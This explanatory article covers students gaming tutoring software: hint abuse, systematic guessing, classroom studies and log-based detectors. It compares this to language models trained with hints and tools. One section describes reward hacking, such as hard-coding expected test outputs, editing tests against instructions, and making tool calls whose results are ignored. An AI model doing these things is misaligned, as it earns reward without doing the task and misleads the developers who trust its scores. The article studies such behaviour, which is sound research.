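# Gaming the system in tutoring software and its parallel in language models that call their own tools and hints

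## Tutoring software, language models and the help each can call on

Students game the system in educational software when they get correct answers and advance by exploiting the program's help and feedback instead of thinking about the material. Specialists in educational data mining, who study the software's records of each click and entry, have measured this behaviour since 2004, mostly in school mathematics. It may have a counterpart in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers now train these models on problems that come with hints, or with access to a calculator or search engine, and score the results. A model could then learn to get a high score by exploiting this help instead of working through the problem, much as some students do.

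### A session with a Cognitive Tutor

Much of the evidence on students comes from Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics programs that originated at Carnegie Mellon University. About 6 percent of US high schools used them in 2005–06, according to *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008). Students in Cognitive Tutor courses spend about 40 percent of class time using the software and the rest in ordinary lessons, according to *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2021).

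The program presents a problem and divides the solution into steps. The student types an entry for each step and learns at once whether it is right. Sale and Muldner built a small algebra tutor of this type for an experiment, described in *Learning with an algebra computer tutor*. An entry in their tutor turned green or red as soon as the student pressed return. When a wrong entry matches a known misconception, a Cognitive Tutor also displays a message about that mistake.

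A student who is stuck can press a hint button. The first hint is general, and each further press brings a more specific one. Sale and Muldner reproduce a sequence of hints from a geometry tutor. The tutor first tells the student to enter the radius of circle A, then asks how to calculate a radius from a diameter, then states that the radius is half the diameter, and finally gives the value, 46.5. Researchers call this last hint, which gives the answer to the step, the bottom-out hint. A student who can't work out a step can copy the answer from it and continue.

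Behind the screen the program also estimates what the student knows. Each step exercises a skill, such as multiplying out a bracket, and the student is supposed to leave a unit only after mastering all of its skills. Cognitive Tutors make the estimate with a method named Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. For each skill the program stores a probability *p* that the student knows it. Two settings allow for luck and carelessness: *g* is the chance that a student without the skill gets the step right anyway, and *s* is the chance that a student with the skill slips. After a correct first attempt, the new estimate is

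*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

and after a first attempt that is an error or a request for a hint, it is

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)].

The program then raises the estimate by a fixed fraction of its remaining distance from 1, to account for what the student may have learned from the step. If *p* is 0.45, *g* is 0.2, *s* is 0.1 and the fraction is 0.1, a correct first attempt raises the estimate to about 0.81, while an error or a hint request lowers it to about 0.18. Once *p* passes a threshold, commonly 0.95, the program counts the skill as mastered and stops choosing problems to practise it.

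### One step of algebra

A talk by Koedinger, in *Learning Science and Technology to Understand Your Domain and Improve Student Learning*, gives the example of a student who has to write the next line after 3(2x − 5) = 9. The tutor accepts 6x − 15 = 9, the result of multiplying out the bracket, and 2x − 5 = 3, the result of dividing both sides by 3. It rejects 6x − 5 = 9, where the student has multiplied the first term in the bracket but forgotten the second.

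Honest use can include mistakes and hints. A student solving 3(2x − 5) = 9 writes 6x − 5 = 9, sees it marked wrong, reads that the second term must also be multiplied, and corrects the line. Another student doesn't know how to begin, asks for a hint, reads that the 3 should be distributed across the parentheses, and works out the result.

Hint abuse means asking for hints quickly and repeatedly until the software gives the answer. For example, a student presses the hint button several times in a couple of seconds, stops at the message to enter 6x − 15 = 9, and copies the equation. LearnLab's *Help abuse*, a glossary entry from a research centre on learning, describes students who click through the earlier hints too fast to read them, then study the last one for some time before typing.

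Systematic guessing means entering answers rapidly in order until the software accepts one, and it requires no hints. A student who has seen that the line should look like 6x minus something can type 6x − 5, then 6x − 6, then 6x − 7, and the eleventh entry will be right. Later in the same problem, where the answer is x = 4, counting up from 1 takes four tries. With multiple-choice boxes, the student clicks them all.

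All of these students end up with the same correct line on the screen, but their logs differ in the order of the actions and the seconds between them. A gaming detector is a set of rules, or a classifier trained on examples, that uses this order and timing to label stretches of a student's log as gaming or not.

A patient student can advance by gaming the tutor without learning, even though the mastery estimate doesn't count copied hints or a string of wrong guesses as success on the first try. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues pointed out that the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and that teachers sometimes move students on to the next lesson to keep them from falling too far behind the class. Designers had already split help into several levels, partly because students overused an earlier feature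 that gave the answer on demand, but students responded by clicking through the levels.

Rapid clicking is still weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) proposes that some students skip the abstract hints because they want a concrete solution to study, and that a bottom-out hint can serve them as a worked example. If so, what students do after the answer appears matters as much as how they reached it. Sale and Muldner's experiment is consistent with this view. They gave one group of undergraduates only general hints and the other only bottom-out hints, and found no significant difference in learning among the 47 students analysed, though a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect. Opening more hints was more favourably related to test scores in the group with general hints, but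 students chose how many to open, so this may reflect which students asked for hints as well as what the hints told them.

### Cheating, idleness and the history of a name

Gaming resembles cheating, but Baker and colleagues distinguish them because cheating breaks a system's rules, while gaming exploits loopholes in those rules. They compare gaming to test preparation for the SAT, the American college admission test. Companies openly teach candidates to guess better by using the structure of the questions, and most people accept this, though few would accept copying from a neighbour. Similarly, a student who presses the tutor's hint button eight times breaks no rule, since the tutor provides the button for students to use.

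Researchers took longer to distinguish gaming from off-task behaviour, which usually means chatting about something else, surfing the web or staring into space. The 2004 study classed gaming as off-task because the student's aim was not to learn, though it conceded in a footnote that gaming would count as on-task if being on task meant looking at the screen. The observers recorded gaming separately, and it was the only kind of off-task behaviour with a significant link to lower test scores. A student who talks to a friend for five minutes comes back to the same unsolved step, while a student who games has got past it. In *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective, Baker writes that he and his colleagues dropped the off-task view after that one paper, and that he has regretted the paper's title ever since.

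The behaviour is much older than the name. Baker traces the first report to Tait, Hartley and Anderson in 1973, whose pupils did computer-aided exercises over a teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. Further reports followed in the 1990s. In 2000 Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger wrote of "hint abuse", which covered one form of the behaviour, and some researchers spoke of "sleazing", a term coined by a high-school student that was too rude for most journals. Baker wanted a general term, could not think of one and held a contest. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won with "gaming the system", and the term first appeared in print in two papers in 2004. The broader name made it easier to recognise the same behaviour outside tutoring software, for instance in online discussion forums, and to connect it with work on schools and hospitals that meet official targets by dubious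 means.

Students may game the system because they misunderstand what an exercise is for. *The Help Tutor*, by Roll, Aleven and McLaren, lists mistaken rules that students seem to follow when they use help, including the belief that a correct answer means the goal has been achieved. This is a misunderstanding for a student, but a language model in training may have no goal other than a correct answer.

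### How a language model comes to be rewarded

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or fragment is, given the text so far. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the network to predict huge amounts of existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more likely.

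A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during this training. Suppose the task is a mathematics problem and the model produces eight rollouts. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If three are right, the average reward is 0.375. In a common scheme, the training algorithm subtracts this average from each rollout's reward, which gives +0.625 for a correct rollout and −0.375 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the network to make the text of the correct rollouts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. Over many thousands of problems, the model shifts towards whatever kinds of working tend to end in reward.

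When all eight rollouts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore have a good reason to add hints to hard problems, so that some attempts succeed. In this simple form of training, the reward applies to the whole rollout, so when a rollout reaches the right answer, training also reinforces any pointless search or lucky guess it contains.

Language models can engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. For example, if developers reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, the model can earn the same reward by writing a program that solves the problem or one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The second approach resembles gaming, but reward hacking is the wider term because it also covers conduct closer to cheating,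 such as altering the tests when the instructions forbid it.

A tool call is text that a model writes to run an outside program. To multiply 17 by 243, for example, the model writes the multiplication in an agreed format. The software around the model recognises the format, runs a calculator and inserts the result, 4131, into the text, and the model continues from there. Toolformer, which researchers at Meta presented in 2023, showed that a model could learn to place such calls in its own text. In tool-call hacking, a model makes calls that satisfy the reward, but its answer does not depend on what the tools return. For example, a model rewarded for consulting sources may run a search and ignore the results.

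### Three kinds of help

Language models get three kinds of help, which differ in who writes the help and where its information comes from. The first is a hint supplied by a person, a dataset or a second model, and it is the closest to the hint button in tutoring software. It might be a piece of advice or the opening lines of a worked solution, and it adds information that the model may lack. The second is a hint that the model writes for itself, using its own network. This can still be useful, but it contains no new facts unless the solution was in the model's input when it wrote the hint, in which case the hint may simply pass on the answer. The third is a tool call, which brings in outside information, with the model selecting when to make the call and what query to send.

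Self-inserted help is a tool call, help request or hint that the model itself writes or places in its working. The term does not cover hints supplied to the model. Students have only a limited version of self-inserted help, because they decide when to ask for a hint but somebody else wrote it.

The comparison between students and models is weakest on the purpose of the help. A tutor gives hints so that students can eventually work without them. Koedinger and Aleven explain that when a student needs assistance with a skill, the program will bring the skill up again later so that the student can show mastery without assistance. The natural measure is therefore unaided performance, meaning success on similar tasks without hints or other help. The same measure suits a model that trains with supplied hints, because its users will not supply them. Researchers can also look at hint reliance, which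 is how much more probable a correct rollout is with the hint than without it, on a log scale. A value of zero means the hint makes no difference, and a high value means the model may not succeed without it.

A model's tools, on the other hand, usually stay available. A model doesn't need to multiply long numbers unaided if it will always have a calculator, and training can't teach it this morning's news, so it has to search. Heavy tool use is therefore not in itself a sign of gaming, and a poor score with the tool switched off may only mean that the model sensibly relies on the tool. A better test is whether the model needed the tool's output and whether a different output would have changed its answer.

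The evidence must show whether models trained with hints and tools learn shortcuts like those of students who game the system. It must also show whether a detector could distinguish these shortcuts from productive use of help by analyzing the log of a model's tool calls and hints, as gaming detectors analyze a student's clicks.

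## Classroom observation: how often students game and what it costs

Research on how gaming harms learning starts from one small study. For their 2004 paper, Baker and colleagues followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in five classrooms at two suburban schools in the north-eastern United States, as they used a short Cognitive Tutor unit on scatterplots. The students watched a narrated slide presentation, took a pre-test, worked with the tutor for two class periods and then took a post-test. In each test, they had to draw the right scatterplot from a data set with four variables, two of them irrelevant to the question. The researchers wrote two nearly identical test exercises and swapped their order for half of the students, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

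While the students worked, two of the researchers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order they had fixed before class so that noisy students would not draw their attention. They watched with their peripheral vision while pretending to look at somebody else. They put the first behaviour they saw into one of six categories: working, talking about the work, talking about something else, doing something else alone, doing nothing, and gaming. They recorded gaming only if the student made several rapid and systematic wrong entries or help requests within the 20 seconds.

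The observers made 563 observations, about eight per student. They saw gaming in 3 percent of them and off-task conversation in 11 percent. But 17 of the 70 students, or 24 percent, gamed at least once while an observer was watching.

The true share of students who gamed at some point was probably higher. If a student games a tenth of the time, there is a 43 percent chance that eight random observations will all miss it. The figures for individual students are also rough. Three percent of the 563 observations is about 17, spread over 17 students, so the observers must have caught most of these students only once.

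Rates of gaming vary widely between tutors. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, put the usual range at 3 to 10 percent, but at 20 to 40 percent for step-by-step tutors with hints, like the chemistry tutor they studied. Part of the difference may come from how researchers count, because many of these figures come from logs divided into short runs of actions, and a run of eight clicks isn't the same unit as 20 seconds of a lesson.

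### The link with test scores

The class learned from the tutor, with the average score rising from 40 percent on the pre-test to 71 percent on the post-test. Students who gamed more tended to score lower on the post-test, with a correlation of −0.38. That is about as strong as the link between post-test scores and what students knew beforehand (0.32) or their general achievement in the course (0.36). Squaring the correlation shows that gaming is associated with about 14 percent of the variation in post-test scores.

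Baker and colleagues controlled for pre-test scores and general achievement, in case weaker students simply gamed more, and the correlation between gaming and post-test scores only weakened to −0.34. Off-task conversation had a weaker correlation with post-test scores (−0.19, not statistically significant), although it took up more than three times as much of the lesson as gaming. This fits poorly with an older theory of classroom learning, which holds that off-task students learn less because they spend less time on the material. If lost time were the only reason, conversation should have reduced learning more than gaming.

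The researchers then looked at the eight students who gamed most, each of whom they had seen gaming in more than 10 percent of observations. All eight had scored 17 percent or less on the pre-test, so the fairest comparison was with the 24 students who had also scored in that range but had never been seen gaming.

| Group | Students | Average pre-test | Average post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |
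| Never seen gaming, pre-test of 17% or less | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Seen gaming in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |

The two groups with low pre-test scores started one point apart and ended 24 points apart. A gap that large would matter to teachers, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. One group had only eight students, and the test gave p = 0.10, so if gaming made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 points in favour of the gaming students to about 53 points against them.

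The grouping is also fragile, because a student seen gaming in one of eight observations has a rate of 12.5 percent and can land in the high group on that sighting alone. The pre-test shows little about how the groups differed, since both scored close to zero. Two students who can't draw any of a scatterplot may still differ greatly in arithmetic, reading or patience. These weaknesses don't all bias the result in the same direction. If some of the 24 comparison students gamed unseen, the real gap between gaming and not gaming could be larger than the one in the table.

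Even with more students, the study could not have shown that gaming caused lower scores, because nobody assigned students to game or not to game. Controlling for the pre-test removes only the differences that the pre-test measures. Correlations like this can mislead. In the same data, students who talked more with the teacher or classmates about the subject matter also scored lower on the post-test (−0.24), and that link survived the same controls, but few people would conclude that discussing mathematics stops children from learning it. Students who gamed more also did more of this talking (0.37), perhaps because they were also asking other people for answers, or because teachers went over to students they saw gaming. The researchers could not tell which.

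A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if the gaming stopped. Baker and colleagues raised the possibility that gaming is a symptom of a student's general approach to the software. If so, a tutor that blocked gaming would leave learning unchanged. The intervention trials that followed could test this.

### Gaming that does no harm

Walonoski and Heffernan (2006), in *Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in ITS*, noted that gaming harms some students and not others. The difference may depend on what the student already knows. A student who knows how to multiply out a bracket can click through to the answer to save typing and lose nothing, but one who has never understood that step misses a chance to learn it.

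Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2008) built a detector that uses log data to separate two types of gaming with different learning outcomes. The detector also worked on students and lessons outside its training data. This is more convincing than dividing students into harmed and unharmed by test results alone, since some students in any group do well. An average correlation such as −0.38 therefore probably mixes students for whom gaming went with a large loss in learning and students for whom it went with none.

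Bottom-out hints are the clearest case of students making the same clicks for different purposes. Shih and colleagues proposed that a student can study one as a worked example, and they tested this on the logs of 39 students using a geometry tutor. They estimated how long a student thought about the hint, ignoring how the student had reached it.

The log doesn't record thinking time, so they estimated it in two parts. For thinking before an answer, they took the student's median time between seeing a bottom-out hint and entering the correct answer, and subtracted the student's fastest time for any answer, about one second, to allow for typing. For thinking afterwards, they took the median time before the student's next action and subtracted the time the same student usually took at that point after solving a step without a bottom-out hint. If a student typically enters the answer 8 seconds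 after the hint and then takes 11 seconds over the next action, where 9 would be normal, the estimate is 7 seconds of thinking before the answer and 2 after it, or 9 in all.

Among 18 students who used the ordinary tutor, this estimate correlated at 0.48 with learning gain, compared with 0.23 for total time on the tutor. The other students had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem, which made their reflection time easier to measure. For them, the correlation was 0.41. The estimate had no real relation to pre-test scores in either group, so it was not just a measure of how much geometry students already knew.

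The groups are small, and with 18 students a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value close to zero or as high as about 0.77. Students who spend longer on a hint may also be more conscientious in ways that don't appear in the log. Still, the result is a good reason not to count every quick click-through to the last hint as harmful gaming. The measure also doesn't depend on intention. A student may click through the hints just to get the answer and then look at it long enough to learn something.

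Bottom-out hints don't necessarily teach well. In *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*, Muldner, Burleson and colleagues (2011) studied the logs of college students who used Andes, a physics tutor. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how likely a student was to learn a rule after seeing a hint about it. The probability was only about 25 percent, according to a later summary by Sale and Muldner, and was similar for general and bottom-out hints. Students who skip the general hints may not miss much if those hints rarely work.

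*The impact of off-task and gaming behaviors on learning* (Cocea, Hershkovitz and Baker, 2009) examined whether each behaviour makes students learn less from the step they are on or uses up time, so that they practise fewer steps. It found that gaming tends to reduce learning from the current step, while off-task behaviour tends to reduce the number of steps practised. This would explain why gaming, seen in 3 percent of the 2004 observations, mattered more than off-task chat, seen in 11 percent.

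Evidence at this level depends heavily on labelling each step correctly. *The Fine-Grained Impact of Gaming (?) on Learning* (Gong, Beck and colleagues, 2010) has a question mark in its title, which is fair. On a single step, researchers can see two fast clicks and an answer, but they have to infer that the student was avoiding thought.

### Why students game

When Baker was a doctoral student, a senior colleague resigned from his thesis committee less than 72 hours before Baker was due to present his proposal. The colleague argued that something as complex as gaming must have many causes, and that Baker should pick one mechanism and design an experiment to prove it. In his retrospective, Baker defends his open-ended approach but accepts that gaming has many causes.

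In the 2004 classrooms, students with lower pre-test scores gamed more (a correlation of −0.27), and all eight frequent gamers came from the bottom of the range. But the 24 students in the comparison group knew just as little, and the observers never saw them game. Low prior knowledge may give students a reason to game, but most of the students who had it did not.

A lasting lack of interest fits the data poorly as an explanation for gaming. A student who doesn't care about scatterplots should also chat, daydream and surf the web more than other students, but frequent gamers did these things in 15 percent of observations and students who never gamed did them in 14 percent.

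This left Baker and colleagues with two explanations that they could not separate. One was performance orientation, where a student cares more about finishing the work and looking successful than about learning from it. Such a student would learn less throughout the lesson, including on the steps they did not game, and gaming would be only a visible sign of the problem. The other was learned helplessness, where a student who has failed early decides they are no good at the subject and avoids whatever looks hard. That student would game the steps they most needed to practise, so even a little gaming could greatly reduce their learning.

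Later work has given little support to performance orientation as an explanation for gaming. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) tested it directly. *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues) cites that study and two others for the conclusion that students' stable goals, motivation and attitudes play only a small part in predicting who games. Cocea and colleagues found that gaming harms learning on the step itself, which fits better with the helplessness account, where the loss falls on the gamed steps. This doesn't prove helplessness, because copying an answer would prevent learning on that step whatever the student believed about their own ability.

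Boredom is harder to judge, because a student who is generally interested in a subject can still be bored during a particular lesson. The 2004 observers recorded students' behaviour but had no category for their feelings. Baker and colleagues report that short-term emotional states seem to matter much more than stable attitudes. But bored students do not always turn to gaming. According to Baker, laboratory studies in the United States and classroom studies in the Philippines found that bored students tended to stay bored, while students in American classrooms seemed to relieve their boredom by going off-task for a while. Bored students who can talk to a neighbour may have less need to game the tutor.

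### The student or the lesson

If stable attitudes predict so little, the software itself might provoke gaming. In 2007 Baker tested whether the student or the lesson better predicts how much gaming occurs in a session. In a middle-school mathematics tutor, the lesson accounted for 55 percent of the variation in gaming and the student for 16 percent. The lesson was the better predictor even though the model had 240 adjustable terms for students and only 35 for lessons, and extra terms normally improve the fit by chance alone.

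The result was much closer for an algebra tutor, where the lesson and the student each accounted for 18 percent. Baker counted this in the lesson's favor because it reached that figure with 21 terms, compared with 58 for the student.

Muldner and colleagues found the opposite, that knowing the student predicted gaming better than knowing the problem. They built their own gaming detector for logs from Andes, a tutor that students in six college physics classes used for homework and test preparation. The result surprised them, so they repeated the analysis on high-school students using the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, and the student was again the better predictor.

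Baker compared how much gaming depended on the student and on the whole lesson, while Muldner and colleagues compared the student with the single problem and used a different detector. College students doing homework also choose when and how to work, which leaves more room for personal habits than a supervised lesson does. That can't explain the algebra result, which came from high-school students using the same family of software. But Baker's own algebra figures were nearly even, so a different method could easily reverse the result. The strong evidence that the lesson matters more comes from the middle-school tutor, and the Andes and algebra logs are not directly relevant to it.

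Other work suggests that the software matters more than the students. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, a later paper on building detectors, cites another study in which gaming differed more between learning environments than between student populations. Both probably matter, and their relative influence likely depends on how varied the lessons and the students are. If every lesson in a tutor followed one template, differences between lessons could explain almost none of the variation in gaming.

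Baker's team then studied which features of a lesson make students game it. For a study published in 2009, six people, including three tutor designers and a mathematics teacher, listed 79 ways tutor lessons can differ, such as the reading level of the hints and whether a problem is about being a rock star. The team coded about twenty algebra lessons on these features and used a detector on around 1.2 million logged actions to estimate how often students gamed each lesson.

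A statistical procedure reduced the 79 features to six groups, one of which predicted gaming and accounted for 29 percent of its variation. Most of the features in that group describe lessons that are unclear or abstract. Students gamed more where the toolbar icons were hard to understand, where the same number stood for two different things in one problem, where hints described general principles, where reading a hint did not help on later steps, and where it was unclear which step came first. Gaming was also somewhat more common in lessons where the last hint stated what to do, though that result fell short of statistical significance.

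Students gamed less in lessons with more text unrelated to the mathematics, the sort of detail writers add to make a problem less dry. Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues first reported that students gamed more in lessons with no story problems at all. Their *Erratum for Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"* withdrew this finding as an analysis error and reported that students gamed those lessons less than the lack of text would predict. Many of them were equation-solving lessons, where students also spent only 4.4 percent of their time off-task, compared with 14.1 percent in other lessons. Something about solving equations line by line seems to hold students' attention without a story.

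Together, the group of unclear features, the missing first step and the equation-solving format accounted for 56 percent of the variation in average gaming rates across some twenty lessons. Zhang and colleagues describe this as more than five times what traits such as interest in mathematics explain, but the comparison overstates the software's role because the 56 percent leaves out differences between students within the same lesson. With 79 candidate features and so few lessons, some features were also bound to match the gaming rates by chance. One feature in the selected group made no sense, since it linked more gaming to the absence of a particular software fault, and Baker and colleagues attributed it to a single unusual lesson. A sounder test is to rewrite the lessons and see whether gaming falls. In *Closing the Loop*, Baker planned such a test for a high-school algebra course in 2010–11.

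### What gaming students say aloud

All of this evidence comes from watching students or reading their logs, which doesn't show what they are thinking. Researchers have usually treated gaming as a form of disengagement. To find out whether students are mentally disengaged when they game, Zhang and colleagues analysed recordings of ten university students who had thought aloud while using a chemistry tutor. The problems were on stoichiometry, which involves converting between grams, moles and numbers of molecules. A researcher prompted students to keep talking if they fell silent for more than five seconds.

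The team cut the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each, and two coders, who agreed closely on a shared sample, marked 39 of the clips as gaming. They also sorted the students' remarks into four kinds: taking in information (such as reading a hint), planning, carrying out a step, and noticing an error.

The students talked more while gaming, averaging 105 words per clip against 74 in the other clips. The difference was 18 percent after adjusting for how talkative each student was. They took in information in 46 percent of gaming clips and 24 percent of the rest. They planned slightly less often in gaming clips (21 against 27 percent) and noticed errors slightly more often (26 against 19 percent).

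When gaming, students' remarks also went straight from reading to acting more often, and from a plan to an action less often, than at other times. One student read out a hint about where to put a molecular weight, wondered what it meant, and said, "I'll just put 3204 here." Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaming students can be mentally active but react to the tutor instead of planning ahead, and they adopt the phrase "self-regulated non-learning" to describe this.

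The evidence that gaming students were not simply disengaged is fairly good, but the word counts exaggerate it. A student who abuses hints sees more of them, and reading them aloud adds words without much thought. The planning result is weaker than it looks in the paper, which gives an implausibly narrow margin of error. The percentages correspond to about 8 of 39 gaming clips and 21 of 78 others, so two more gaming clips with a plan would have nearly erased the difference.

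The setting matters too. A colleague asked Baker why anyone should study gaming, since the students she brought into her laboratory stopped as soon as she told them to. In the classrooms he observed, when a teacher told a student to stop, the student typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Baker takes this as a sign that gaming in a laboratory may have different causes and last for a different length of time. The ten chemistry students were adult volunteers who each received a $15 gift card, and they may have gamed for different reasons than a 13-year-old who wants to finish the unit. They still gamed in a third of the clips, even with a researcher listening and prompting them to talk.

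## Log data: how gaming detectors are built and how well they last

Tutoring software records what every student does all year. Gaming detectors use these records to find gaming that nobody saw, since a classroom observer can watch only one student at a time. To build a detector, researchers have people label a sample of the log. They then turn the log into numbers and look for rules or a formula that reproduces the labels.

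### From clicks to labels

*Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues, 2022) uses logs from MATHia, the current name of the Cognitive Tutor. Each line of a log describes one action. It gives the time, the problem and step, what the student typed, the skill involved and the program's estimate of how likely the student is to know that skill. It also records the result as a correct answer, an error, an error the tutor recognises as a common misconception, a first hint or a deeper hint. The log doesn't record the student's reasons, so a person has to judge whether the student was gaming.

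Researchers building the earliest detectors took these judgements from live observation, such as the 20-second glances that Baker and colleagues used in 2004. Observation gives a rough share of the time each student spent gaming, but it doesn't show which clicks in the log were gaming. Later researchers mostly used text replays, in which a coder reads a short excerpt of the log, called a clip, as a list of actions. Levin and colleagues cut clips of 20 seconds or eight actions, whichever ended later. One coder labelled 594 usable clips, 31 of them (about 5 percent) as gaming.

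Coders often disagree, and researchers measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters because gaming is rare. Two coders who each labeled a random 5 percent of clips as gaming would agree about 90 percent of the time, almost always because both had labeled a clip as not gaming.

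Levin's two coders reached a kappa of 0.62 on a trial set of 60 clips. If two coders each mark a share *p* of clips as gaming, the chance that the second coder agrees with a gaming label from the first is *p* + κ(1 − *p*), which is about 64 percent here. *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models* (Paquette, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports labels that fit this estimate. Two experts read the same 600 clips. One marked 29 as gaming and the other marked 33, but only 19 clips were marked by both. Some apparent detector errors are therefore disagreements among the human coders.

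### From labels to a classifier

The next step is to compute features, the numbers that describe each clip. Levin and colleagues used 17 measures for each action, including the seconds it took, how unusual that time was for the step, the errors in the last five actions, the help requests in the last eight, and the tutor's estimate of the student's knowledge. They then summarised each measure over the clip in nine ways, such as its average, minimum and maximum, giving 153 features per clip.

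Other teams also measure pauses around help. In *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge* (2005), Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger studied ASSISTments, a web-based mathematics tutor. They counted how often students paused to read a hint, how often they asked for one before trying anything, and how often they acted again less than four seconds after an answer.

An algorithm then looks for a way to predict the labels from the features. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether most of the last five actions were on the same step and, if so, the next might be whether most of them were errors. The algorithm chooses the questions and cut-off values that best separate gaming clips from the rest. Random forests and XGBoost, a newer method, combine the predictions of many trees.

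Gaming is so rare that a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 95 percent of the time. Levin and colleagues therefore generated artificial gaming clips, similar to the real ones, until gaming made up half of the training data. They left the test data unchanged.

The researchers also tested each detector on students who were not in its training data. A detector could do well on the students it was trained on by matching their individual habits, which would not help in a new class. The researchers divided the students into four groups, trained on three, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group.

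The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which older papers write as A′. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen gaming clip as more likely to be gaming than a randomly chosen non-gaming clip. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. With an AUC of about 0.93, it might catch 80 percent of gaming clips while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the others. If 52 of 1,000 clips involved gaming, it would flag about 42 of them along with 95 clips without gaming, so fewer than a third of the flagged clips would show gaming.

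### Six actions and a simple rule

Experts can also write detection rules directly. Huang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*, quote one from a detector that Paquette and two colleagues published in 2014. The rule flags a student who enters a wrong answer, then a similar wrong answer in the same place, then another similar answer there.

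Similarity here means a small Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one entry into the other. For this example, suppose two entries count as similar if the distance is at most 2.

In the invented log below, two students have to write the line after 3(2x − 5) = 9. The correct entry is 6x − 15 = 9.

| Student | Pause before entry | Entry | Result | Distance from last entry | Errors so far | Estimated knowledge before the step |
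|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 s | 6x − 5 = 9 | known misconception | – | 1 | 0.18 |
| Ana | 2 s | 6x − 6 = 9 | wrong | 1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Ana | 2 s | 6x − 7 = 9 | wrong | 1 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Ben | 5 s | 6x − 5 = 9 | known misconception | – | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 3 s | 6x + 15 = 9 | wrong | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 2 s | 6x − 15 = 9 | right | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |

The rule flags both students. It is right about Ana, who is counting up until something works. Ben is working quickly and carelessly. He forgets to multiply the second term, fixes that but gets the sign wrong, and then fixes the sign. Each change corrects a real mistake, but his entries differ by only a character or two, so the rule can't distinguish his corrections from guesses.

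Timing doesn't distinguish the two students either. Both made two further attempts within four seconds of the previous one, so the count that Feng and colleagues used would be the same for each. The researchers themselves warned that good students can often correct an answer quickly.

The estimate of prior knowledge separates the two, and a trained classifier could learn to use it. But a rule that never flagged students with a high estimate would miss those who know the skill and game anyway. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find students who are missing a chance to learn, but not if it is to count gaming.

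### Learning from observed students

Baker and colleagues built their first detector in 2004 and improved it the following year. Baker, Corbett and colleagues describe the later version in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*. They had classroom observations but no labels for individual actions, so they used a latent response model, which fills in the missing labels as an intermediate step. A formula predicts whether each action is gaming, and these predictions are used to calculate a share of gaming for each student. The algorithm then adjusts the formula until the predicted shares are close to what the observers recorded. The formula uses 26 basic features and their squares and products.

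The team trained the 2005 version to find only the students whose gaming went with poor learning. Within the original lesson and year group, it had an AUC of 0.85 for telling these students from students never seen gaming, and 0.96 for telling them from students who gamed but did not learn poorly. Both figures come from comparing pairs of students, so they are weak evidence about whether the detector could pick out the right ten seconds of a lesson, which is a harder task.

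The researchers had seen students teach each other new ways to game, so another class might game differently and the detector might not work there. They tested this with a second group, from the same schools a year later, that gamed 88 percent more often. A detector trained on the first group scored 0.85 on that group and 0.76 on the second. One trained on the second group scored 0.92 on that group and 0.77 on the first. Both detectors still did much better than chance on the group they weren't trained on.

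The detector performed far worse when moved to another lesson. Students in the second group had also used a lesson on the surface area of solids, from the same curriculum as the scatterplot lesson.

| Trained on | AUC on scatterplots | AUC on geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplots | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Geometry | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Both lessons | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Neither single-lesson detector did significantly better than chance on the other lesson. Training on both lessons seemed to solve this problem, but the combined detector scored only 0.54 for the first group of students on the scatterplot lesson. A detector trained on the scatterplot lesson alone had scored 0.77 for those students.

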